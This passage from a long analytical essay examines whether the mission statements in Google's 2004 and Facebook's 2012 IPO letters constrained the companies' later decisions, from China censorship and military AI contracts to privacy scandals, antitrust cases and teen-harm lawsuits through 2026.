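Google went public on August 19, 2004, at an offering price of $85 a share. Unlike Amazon when it listed, Google was already profitable, having earned $106 million the year before. In a letter in the prospectus, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin asked investors to accept that the company might turn down money. Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long term, "even if we forgo some short term gains".

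The promise mostly describes postponed profit, despite the word "forgo". Page and Brin also wrote that they would be better served "in all other ways", which leaves room for benefits other than money. But they didn't explain what the company would do if a good deed cost shareholders money permanently.

### Which promises anyone could check

Several statements in the letter are specific enough that an outsider could later say whether Google had kept them:

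| What Page and Brin wrote | What would break it |
|---|---|
| No smoothing of quarterly results | Timing business decisions to hit a quarter's number |
| No earnings guidance "in the traditional sense" | Publishing quarterly earnings forecasts |
| High-risk projects despite short-term earnings pressure | Dropping them to protect a year's earnings |
| About 1% of equity and profits for a foundation, "in some form" | Giving clearly less |
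| No payment for search results or for inclusion in them | Selling either |
| More employee benefits over time, not fewer | Cutting them |

Nobody could run the same check on "Don't be evil" or on the aim of making the world a better place. The founders' closing summary was more precise, saying they would live up to the motto "by keeping user trust and not accepting payment for search results". Under that definition, censoring search results might count as evil, but working for the military would not. Almost everyone who later quoted the motto against Google used its ordinary, much wider meaning.

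### Risky projects, charity and staff perks

Page and Brin said, for example, that they would fund a project with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project is worth about $100 million on average (0.1 × $1 billion), before discounting for the time it takes to pay off. Funding it for less than that takes nerve, but it is a sound investment for a company that can afford nine failures for every success, and on average its shareholders don't sacrifice anything.

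Google kept this promise. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, Page and Brin recalled that the first Android phone took more than three years to ship and that the system needed another three to reach critical mass. In 2015 Google became part of Alphabet, a new parent company that reports the riskier ventures separately as "Other Bets". These lost $3.6 billion in 2015, $4.8 billion in 2019 and $4.4 billion in 2024. They include Waymo, which grew from a 2009 self-driving car project into a commercial taxi service, and Loon, a project to deliver internet access from balloons, which Alphabet closed in 2021. The losses equalled about 18% of Alphabet's operating income in 2015 but only 4% in 2024, because the advertising business had grown. Page and Brin had told investors to expect roughly this balance, with the "vast majority" of resources going to the main business.

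The letter probably had little to do with Google's willingness to forgo short-term gains. The founders wrote that they had already run Google for the long term as a private company, and after the offering they had the cash and the votes to continue. In 2012 they quoted the letter at length to justify a new class of non-voting shares that would help preserve their control. Page called the passages "clear, well-publicized expectations" and judged them "still remarkably accurate". The founders were using the warning as an excuse, and a fairly good one, since Google had told investors in 2004 that they would have little say.

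The charity promise is harder to judge. In 2005 Google gave $90 million to its new foundation and set a target of giving away the value of three million shares, about 1% of the company, over up to 20 years. Those shares were then worth roughly $900 million. After two stock splits, they would have been worth about $23 billion at the end of 2024, so the amount owed depends heavily on when the shares are valued, which the letter doesn't specify. The share of profits is easier to calculate. In October 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, pledged $1 billion in grants over five years. Alphabet earned about $241 billion from 2018 to 2022, and 1% of that is $2.4 billion. Google could close the gap by counting employee time, which the letter allowed, or free advertising for charities, which the letter's phrase "in some form" might cover. The founders also hoped the foundation might one day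 "eclipse Google itself" in its effect on the world, but it hasn't come close to doing so.

Google broke its promise about benefits even though it could easily have afforded to keep it. In early 2023, after a year in which Alphabet earned $60 billion, the company cut 12,000 jobs and then reduced spending on staff cafés, fitness classes and laptops.

### Payment for search results

Google still doesn't sell places in its ordinary search results, and of the letter's promises, this was the most valuable one to keep. Advertisers would pay a lot for those places, but selling them would damage the product that brings users to the ads. The founders' long-term argument therefore matches the company's interest here.

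Google's product search had listed merchants' goods for free since 2002. In May 2012 Google announced that the US version would include only merchants who paid, and it completed the change that October. The journalist Danny Sullivan, who had covered search engines since the 1990s, pointed out that Google had told investors in 2004 that it did not accept payment for inclusion. Microsoft attacked the change in ads for its own search engine, Bing. Google replied that paying would encourage merchants to keep their information accurate, and it labelled the listings as sponsored.

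One can defend the 2012 change as turning a search service into an advertising service, which the letter permitted as long as Google labelled the ads. Users of the old service would have noticed mainly that merchants now had to pay to appear. A lot of money was involved, because product listings became one of the main forms of retail advertising on Google. The company brought back free listings in its shopping section in 2020, when it was losing ground to Amazon in product search. No regulator or court treated the 2012 change as a breach of a promise to investors.

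In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over the same service, but for a different reason. Google had ranked its own shopping comparisons above competitors' in its general search results, which Page and Brin had described as "unbiased and objective". The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

### Search in China

In January 2006 Google opened a Chinese search site, google.cn, that left out results the government wanted hidden. It told users when it removed results, and it kept Gmail and its blogging service out of the country so that it wouldn't have to hand over users' data. Chinese users could already reach the uncensored google.com, but the government's filters made it slow and often unavailable. Google conceded that filtering went against its mission but argued that offering no usable service would be worse.

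China supplied little of Google's revenue then, but the company was attracted by its fast-growing market of about 111 million internet users. Chris Smith, a Republican congressman who held a hearing on American internet companies in China that February, used the motto to criticise Google. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, had already used it in the company's defence, saying at Davos that Google had drawn up "an evil scale" and concluded that not serving Chinese users at all was the worse evil. This treated a prohibition as something to weigh against alternatives, and almost any decision can be justified that way. Brin was less comfortable. He told reporters in June 2006 that Google had compromised its principles, and he abstained in 2008 when shareholders voted on proposals about censorship and human rights, which the board opposed and which failed.

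On January 12, 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. It said it would stop censoring google.cn even if this meant closing the site. In March it redirected users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Analysts' estimates of its 2010 revenue from China ranged from about $300 million to $600 million, or 1% to 3% of the company's total 2009 revenue of $23.7 billion. Google had about a third of the Chinese search market, well behind the local company Baidu.

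Google's 2010 decision to stop censoring its search results in China is the best example on record of the company giving up money on principle. Its revenue there was small, but it gave up substantial future growth. It is much harder to credit the letter for the decision, because Google had censored results for four years under the same letter. The company changed course after it was hacked. Brin, who had left the Soviet Union as a child, had also come to feel strongly about censorship.

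Google later reconsidered. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that a team had been building a censored search app for China, called Dragonfly, since 2017. China by then had about 800 million internet users. Around 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding to know what they were working on, and some resigned. Pichai defended the project that October, telling an audience that the app could answer well over 99% of queries. In December he told Congress that Google had no plans to launch it, and in July 2019 another executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. The founders' letter did not stop the project, even though Page was chief executive of Alphabet throughout.

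### Drones, the AI Principles and the weapons pledge

Google employees learned in the spring of 2018 that they could change a company decision by protesting. Google had a Pentagon contract for Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war" and citing "Don't be evil" as one of the things that set the company apart. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

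Press reports put Google's share of Maven at between $9 million and $15 million. Leaked emails suggested that its sales staff hoped such work would grow to $250 million a year, only about 0.2% of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Losing skilled engineers to competitors could easily have cost more.

A week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles, which ruled out building AI for weapons, for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and for uses in two other categories of harm. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. These commitments were far more specific than "Don't be evil". In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications,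 and many observers expected Amazon to win, so the expected cost of withdrawing was much less than $10 billion.

Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wrote that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In place of the bans, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. That July, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

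Hassabis and Manyika's argument deserves an answer on its merits, since someone could sincerely believe in 2018 that Google should stay out of weapons and in 2025 that it shouldn't. But the practical point for investors and employees is that the 2018 pledge, though clear and public, lasted less than seven years because Google could withdraw it with a blog post and no shareholder vote. Staff had also lost much of the influence they had over Maven. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after protests in its offices against Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon.

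### Making the quarter

Google has never published quarterly earnings forecasts, so it has formally kept the promise in its 2004 letter. But emails from the US antitrust case over search show that its managers still had a quarterly target to meet.

On February 5, 2019, Jerry Dischler, a senior manager in the advertising business, and a colleague declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem that takes priority over other work. Their email chain, Fisher and Dischler's *Search revenue code yellow* (2019), gives three reasons why search revenue was likely to end the quarter well behind. People were making fewer searches than forecast, revenue-raising changes were running slightly later than the year before, and some advertisers and industries were spending less. A core team would meet three times a week. Its top priority for the delayed changes was to release those planned for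 the quarter during February, and the emergency would end only after revenue met the forecast for at least a week. Dischler asked the recipients to keep quiet partly because "we also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

Page and Brin had promised in 2004 to release improvements to the ads system as soon as they were ready, even if delaying some would make results smoother. The code yellow team sped up changes and delayed none, so it didn't break the promise as worded. But it did this to reach a quarterly forecast, and the founders had written that they would "steer in the opposite direction" from companies that manage themselves to meet forecasts.

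The pressure returned in May, when Dischler warned in an email that if Google didn't "hit plan", it would "miss the street's expectations again" and the market would punish it. The email is quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*. His team was "shaking the cushions" for changes that would bring in money. He testified that he had wanted to get creative "so that we could try to make our quarter". The founders had used nearly the same phrase to describe what other companies do under pressure. According to Marketing Brew (2023), which cites Bloomberg, the finance chief, Ruth Porat, had conveyed the targets to Wall Street. If so, Google faced the pressure that guidance creates even though it declined to publish any.

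In another email, included in a trial exhibit from Google (2023), a manager named Dischler wanted the Chrome browser team to send more searches to Google and asked colleagues "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He warned that another fall in the share price would hurt morale among staff in expensive cities. Yet he was proud of the company's "pure approach" and had not pushed harder because he didn't want to "poison the culture of any team". Ben Gomes, who ran search, also objected that his side of the company was getting too close to the money. These are the best signs in the case that an ideal like the one in the letter held anybody back. But both men were defending a division between search and advertising that engineers were used to, and Dischler appealed to the culture, not to anything Google had told investors.

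The government also used the trial to show what Google could charge advertisers. Dischler agreed that some changes to the ad auctions had raised prices by 5% for the typical advertiser, and that increases of 10% were possible for some queries. According to notes from a 2017 planning discussion, a 10% rise "is believed to be safe", and the company had launched changes at 15% "and heard nothing". Michael Whinston, an economist for the plaintiffs, described Google experiments in which raising prices by 10% raised revenue by about 5%, because advertisers cut back by less than the increase. Dischler also testified, as Marketing Brew reported, that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, said he would describe the changes as producing "better prices or more fair prices". The slides come from the plaintiffs' closing argument and were chosen to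 make Google look bad, but the emails and testimony in them are Google's own.

None of this proves that search itself got worse. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising, found that Google had the best search engine in the industry. But he also cited a 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue even if it significantly reduced the quality of its results. The study shows that Google had little financial reason to keep quality up, so quality depended on the company's own standards. By the time of the trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, search advertising brought in more than $150 billion a year, far more than anything at stake in China or at the Pentagon.

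Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and its opening brief in May, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. It argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Mehta had ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and supply them with results, but he refused to ban its payments to phone makers and browsers for making Google the default. The government wants the appeals court to find that refusal a legal error, and argues that "a competitive window may close" in the meantime, according to MLex (2026). The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on October 21, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*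 (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

In a separate case over the tools websites use to sell advertising, another judge also found that Google had broken the law but, in September 2026, declined to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that both judges left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works for an organisation that filed briefs supporting the government. He also credits Google with originally winning its users by building a better search engine.

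### The engineers who sued over the motto

Three former Google employees, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, tried to make "Don't be evil" legally binding. Google had fired them in November 2019, along with a fourth engineer, Laurence Berland, for what it called "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. The three denied leaking confidential documents and said Google had fired them for circulating a petition that asked it not to work with US Customs and Border Protection.

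On November 29, 2021, the three sued in a California state court. According to Connecticut Public's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed 'Don't Be Evil' motto* (2021), they argued that the motto was part of their contract because it appeared in the code of conduct they had signed when Google hired them. Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, reasoned that the motto "must have meaning" because Google could fire them for breaking the code. She added that juries regularly interpret vague contract terms. Google's best reply would have been that the motto can't be a contract term if each side can define it by its own morality, and that a company may choose its customers.

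Google settled with the engineers in 2022, so no court decided who was right. The settlement also covered related charges before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. The parties did not disclose the terms, according to Silicon UK's *Google Settles Lawsuit With Fired Engineers*. The board's case probably put more pressure on Google than the motto did, since the board had written in May 2021 that Google "arguably violated" labour law by dismissing the engineers.

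"Don't be evil" was still in Google's code of conduct when the engineers sued. Google had removed it from the opening in 2018, which led to reports that it had dropped the phrase, but a September 2020 version still contained it. The engineers did not rely on the 2004 letter, and a victory would have helped only people who had signed the code. A shareholder who had read the motto in the prospectus had signed nothing comparable.

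### Two readings of the same twenty years

An admirer of the letter can say that Google spent two decades doing what most listed companies find very hard. It funded self-driving cars for years before they carried a paying passenger, refused to publish earnings forecasts, and left China in 2010 when it could have stayed. Its executives knew they were leaving a very large market. Baidu, which dominated Chinese search after Google left, had revenue of about $15 billion in 2018, though Google might never have won much of that because the government could have forced it out anyway.

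A sceptic could argue that Google kept to its principles only when doing so cost it little. Refusing to give earnings guidance cost almost nothing, the founders expected the risky projects to be profitable on average, and the Maven contract was tiny. But Google found a way to sell shopping listings when they promised substantial revenue. Its managers worked to meet quarterly targets when the share price was suffering in 2019, and the company dropped its weapons pledge when military AI became a large business.

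The sceptical account fits more of the record, though not all of it. Google left China even though leaving was costly, and it cut staff perks even though they were cheap for a company of its size. The founders' departure does not explain the decline, because Page and Brin gave up their executive posts only in December 2019, after Dragonfly and the code yellow, and kept their controlling votes.

When the motto did lead Google to give something up, it was usually because employees insisted. Page and Brin had addressed their letter to investors, but engineers quoted "Don't be evil" when they objected to Maven, and they could threaten to leave. Shareholders who disliked a decision could sell their shares, but the founders could outvote them.

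## Facebook's 2012 letter and the claim that mission comes before money

Google's founders asked investors to accept that the company might forgo some short-term gains. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, went further and told investors that making money wasn't the company's purpose. Facebook "was not originally created to be a company", Zuckerberg (2012) wrote in *Facebook IPO*, the ABC News reprint of his letter. He had built it to make the world "more open and connected". The letter was part of the prospectus that Facebook filed on February 1, 2012. Facebook then had 845 million monthly users, according to Silicon Republic, and Zuckerberg was 27.

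The best-known sentence in Mark Zuckerberg's letter was "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines Facebook's 'social mission'* interpreted it as a possible warning to shareholders not to expect dividends to come before the mission.

### A mission that was supposed to pay

Zuckerberg called the company's way of working the "Hacker Way", by which he meant releasing things early, learning from the mistakes and improving constantly. He listed five values:

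- Focus on Impact
- Move Fast
- Be Bold
- Be Open
- Build Social Value

Zuckerberg wrote under "Move Fast" that people who never break anything probably aren't moving fast enough. He also expected employees to think every day about creating real value for the world, under "Build Social Value". He didn't say when an employee should hold a product back.

Zuckerberg did explain why investors would benefit. He said that building a strong and valuable company was the best way to achieve the mission, and that pursuing the mission would create the most value for shareholders over the long term. In the prospectus's risk factors, Facebook similarly said it might make product decisions that reduced short-term revenue if it believed they fit the mission, helped users overall and would therefore improve its results later. Facebook was again describing delayed profit. Like Bezos, Zuckerberg assumed that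 the interests he described would eventually align, so he gave no rule for cases in which they didn't.

Suppose engineers find a change that would reduce bullying but permanently lower advertising revenue by 1%. Someone who believes that services come before money should make the change, and could quote the letter in support. But someone could also quote the letter to refuse it, on the grounds that money pays for better services.

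The mission was also easy to change because it was in a letter, not the charter. In June 2017 Zuckerberg replaced it with one about building community and bringing the world closer together. In February 2022 he revised the values too, keeping "Move Fast" and dropping "Build Social Value", and neither change needed a shareholder vote.

### Security spending and the fall in the share price

On November 1, 2017, Facebook reported a quarterly profit of $4.7 billion, 79% more than a year earlier. Zuckerberg then told investors that he had ordered so much spending on security that it would "significantly impact our profitability". He added that "protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits". Facebook planned to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 within about a year. Its finance chief, David Wehner, expected total expenses to grow by 45% to 60% in 2018.

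Facebook's expenses grew by 51% in 2018, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, fell to 45% from 50% in 2017. Profit still rose from $15.9 billion to $22.1 billion because revenue grew by 37%. Zuckerberg had done what he said he would, although the extra expenses also paid for data centres, video and new staff across the company.

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook, would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, which would normally mean they saw fewer ads. The shares fell more than 4% the next day. Three weeks later he disclosed that earlier changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, roughly 5% of the total, or two minutes per daily user.

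The feed change probably wasn't a pure sacrifice, since getting users to interact more could protect the business. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, comments and other interactions had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Researchers at the company later found that the new ranking rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract comments. In 2020 an employee who had discussed a wider fix with Zuckerberg reported that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with its measure of interactions. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

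The largest market reaction came on July 26, 2018, when Facebook's shares dropped 19% after Wehner told investors that revenue growth would slow sharply and that the operating margin would fall to the mid-30s over several years. The drop wiped out about $119 billion, the largest one-day loss for any American company at that point. Only some of the loss came from putting the mission first. Wehner attributed the slowdown partly to giving users more choice about privacy, but also to exchange rates and new formats that carried less advertising.

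Zuckerberg kept spending on security after the fall, which is the best evidence that he meant his warning. But he had given it the same week a Facebook lawyer answered questions in Congress about Russian propaganda during the 2016 election. YouTube was under similar pressure, and a month later it announced that Google would have more than 10,000 people dealing with harmful content. Google's founders had not promised this in their letter. Politicians and advertisers probably influenced both companies more than the letters their founders had written years before.

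In April 2018, Zuckerberg repeated the warning almost word for word in written testimony to Congress, when he had to answer for Cambridge Analytica.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, collected data for it through a personality quiz app on Facebook, which about 270,000 people installed. Facebook then let apps collect information about users' friends too, so he obtained data on up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper report in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted. It didn't notify the people affected until April 2018, after *The New York Times* and *The Observer* had published the story.

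The mission gave Facebook little reason to restrict the apps. Letting outside developers use data about friends attracted developers and users, and it made the world more open and connected in the sense Zuckerberg had described to investors. Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, took the idea to an extreme in a 2016 memo that leaked two years later. He wrote that Facebook connects people and "that's why all the work we do in growth is justified", even if someone died in a terrorist attack coordinated on Facebook. Bosworth said he had never agreed with the memo and had written it to provoke a debate, and Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. The memo still shows how easily an employee could use the mission to argue against restraint.

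In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that it had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. The penalty was by far the largest for privacy violations at that point and equalled about 23% of Facebook's 2018 profit. The shares had risen nearly 2% on the day the amount leaked. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left the company's incentives to collect data intact. Shareholders also sued over how Facebook had described the risk to investors and over the directors' oversight.

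The affair became much more expensive in October 2026, when New Mexico judge Francis Mathew ordered the company, renamed Meta in 2021, to pay the state $25 billion. A jury had found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). The statements concerned access to users' data, hate speech, misinformation and other policies.

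Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that many of them came from Zuckerberg and his former deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Mathew found that Facebook had continued to make promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. After Cambridge Analytica, for example, it promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified users of just two apps out of thousands. A court could compare this promise, unlike the mission, with what the company did.

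The size of the penalty is harder to defend. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation. The jury counted about 43.9 million violations by multiplying the number of misleading statements by their potential audience in the state, which has about 2.1 million people. That count would have allowed a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $219 billion in total, but Mathew cut it to about $570 per violation. Meta argues that the penalty is unconstitutionally large and that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that Meta has a good chance of reducing the penalty on appeal. Meta had settled related cases with 46 other states and two territories for $459 million, according to Hendricks.

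### What Instagram's researchers found

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. In a 2019 presentation, researchers at Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such problems. On 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. The company also pointed out that some of the studies were very small. These objections are reasonable, because teenagers' own accounts can't prove what caused their distress. But they don't explain why Facebook had failed to produce its research when two senators asked for it a month earlier.

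Haugen told the Senate that the company's leaders knew how to make its services safer but had "put their astronomical profits before people". Zuckerberg replied the same day by pointing to the 2018 News Feed change and asking whether a company focused on profits over people would have made it. That change had reduced the time people spent on Facebook, but Haugen's complaint was about a different product and a different harm.

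### A limit on lost revenue

Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents showing that Meta limited how much revenue it would give up to protect users. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and it charged other suspicious advertisers higher rates to discourage them. According to the documents, in early 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or around $135 million based on revenue of about $90 billion for the first half of 2025.

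Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate ads, but he didn't offer a better one. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also said users' reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and it had internal targets for reducing the share of revenue from such ads.

Even by Meta's account, managers discussed fraud prevention partly in terms of how much revenue the company could afford to lose. That is normal at a large company, and a business that removed every doubtful ad would wrongly reject many honest merchants. But Zuckerberg had told investors that Facebook made money to build better services, and fraudulent ads make the service worse for users. If the documents describe the policy correctly, Meta was willing to give up about $1.50 of every $1,000 in revenue to prevent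 fraud.

### Spending that shareholders disliked

Zuckerberg has been much more willing to give up profit for technologies that he expects to matter later. Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025. Meta's capital spending, most of which pays for data centres and computing equipment, has grown even faster:

| Year | Reality Labs operating loss | Capital spending | Company profit |
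|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | $19.2 billion | $39.4 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | $32.0 billion | $23.2 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | $28.1 billion | $39.1 billion |
| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $39.2 billion | $62.4 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $60.5 billion |

By late 2022 investors had lost patience. Brad Gerstner, whose fund Altimeter owned Meta shares, published an open letter that October urging Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least 20% and limit spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. Three days later the shares fell about 25%, after Meta reported falling profits and forecast higher spending. In November Meta laid off 11,000 people, 13% of its staff.

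Zuckerberg called 2023 the "year of efficiency". Meta's shares rose 23% the day after he announced this and $40 billion of additional share buybacks, and they almost tripled over the year. Meta also cut about 10,000 more jobs. Gerstner could not have forced these changes, since Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes. But Zuckerberg still had a reason to care about the share price, because Meta pays many employees partly in shares and a falling price makes them harder to keep. He also argued that a smaller company would work faster, so he may have come to agree with his critics.

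Zuckerberg kept funding Reality Labs, his favourite project, even as its losses grew by $2.4 billion in 2023, though market pressure made him run the rest of the company more cheaply.

Shareholders objected again when Meta turned to AI. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reported that the company expected to spend $70 billion to $72 billion on capital projects in 2025. The shares fell 11% the next day. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* said investors doubted the AI strategy after a "scarring Reality Labs misallocation of capital", though it considered the shares undervalued. Meta raised its spending anyway, forecasting capital expenditures of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026 in its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose by that amount, but AI spending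 and legal settlements squeezed profit.

Zuckerberg mentioned large bets under "Be Bold" in his 2012 letter, so investors who read it can't easily complain that he didn't tell them. However, his bets on headsets and AI only postpone profit, since he expects both to make money.

### The trials over harm to young users

Thousands of individuals, school districts and governments have sued Meta and other social media companies, alleging that they designed their products to be addictive and harmed children's mental health. The companies deny this. By the end of October 2026 the main cases against Meta had reached this point:

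| Case | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman's claim, Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded $6 million | Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico's child-safety case | $375 million from a jury in March, $567 million from a judge in August | Judge also ordered five years of changes |
| States' cases | Settlements in August worth up to about $18 billion | Judge has approved the main agreement |
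| First school district chosen for trial | Settled with all defendants | Other districts' claims continue |
| Two teenagers' claims, Los Angeles | Meta settled with both in October | Trial due to continue against Snap alone |

Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes most of these outcomes. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the first verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported in July that Meta had appealed. A few more verdicts like this one would cost Meta little, but there are many plaintiffs. In May, Claims Journal (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that school districts' suits could expose the companies to almost $400 billion in theoretical liability.

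The New Mexico child-safety case, separate from the $25 billion privacy case, provides the most evidence about Meta's choices. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the jury considered whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram's head Adam Mosseri and another executive had misled users. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

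Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), quotes a 2020 presentation in which Meta staff described approval as a "huge" reward for teenagers that kept them coming back to Instagram. A diagram in the presentation linked fewer notifications to less time spent. In 2022, Meta's researchers found that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Meta's staff could therefore see a conflict between what kept teenagers on the app and what was good for them, a situation Zuckerberg's letter had left open.

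Biedscheid concluded that Meta had substantially contributed to a youth mental health crisis. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, drew on a 2023 survey to estimate that 21% of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. His estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's. Ward adjusted for other factors recorded in the survey, but unhappy teenagers may also use social media more, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate that effect from harm caused by social media. Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence. He accepted, however, that Meta's services are valuable to many people and that other companies share the responsibility. More American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than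 Instagram.

The two awards total $942 million, less than a week of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta's shares fell less than half a percent after the August ruling, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

### What the states obtained

The August settlements will change more of what Meta does. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and settled separately with Texas for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). A federal judge approved the main agreement after questioning lawyers about the details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denied all wrongdoing, as Scientific American noted.

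By default, users under 18 in the participating states will be limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers. Instagram had let users hide these counts since 2021 but had left them visible by default. An independent auditor will check compliance, and the deal bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026).

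In its announcement, Meta (2026) said it was certain to pay about 70% of the money, $12.7 billion, over ten years, which is about $1.3 billion a year, or 2% of its 2025 profit. Meta will pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay matching sums. The daily limit would then fall to one hour per app. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so restricting a single company protects them less than it appears to. That is probably true, and the condition also protects Meta from losing teenagers to its competitors. The two-hour limit applies either way, so Meta has accepted part of the cost without waiting for other companies.

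Meta accepted that cost eight days after a trial began. In 2024 it had introduced Teen Accounts with some automatic protections, but it took lawsuits from nearly every state to get time limits that teenagers can't switch off themselves.

### Whether the letter made a difference

Facebook's handling of WhatsApp is some evidence that Zuckerberg meant what he wrote in 2012. Facebook bought the messaging service in 2014 for about $19 billion, dropped its annual fee of about a dollar and, in 2016, encrypted all its messages so that the company couldn't read them. WhatsApp earned very little for years. Facebook probably expected to make money from it eventually, but encryption ruled out the most obvious way, targeting ads based on what people wrote to each other.

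Facebook's 2018 security spending is the most likely case of the letter influencing a costly decision, but scrutiny from Congress could also explain it. No public record shows a director or executive citing the letter while such a decision was being made.

Zuckerberg also did not need the letter to justify spending on headsets and AI, because his votes and Meta's profits let him do so whatever investors thought. Telling shareholders about a mission could not excuse misleading users about their data. When he defended the company in 2018 and 2021, he cited what it had recently spent or changed. For most of these years, the company's conduct had causes other than the letter.

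The mission itself may be the main reason. Facebook measured its progress in connecting people by counting users and their interactions, and increases in both usually brought in more advertising revenue. A teenager who couldn't stop scrolling at 2 a.m. counted as a success for both the mission and revenue. An AI developer whose stated mission is safety, by contrast, can sell a great deal of a product and still plainly fail at its mission.

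## Founder voting control as the power to act on a letter

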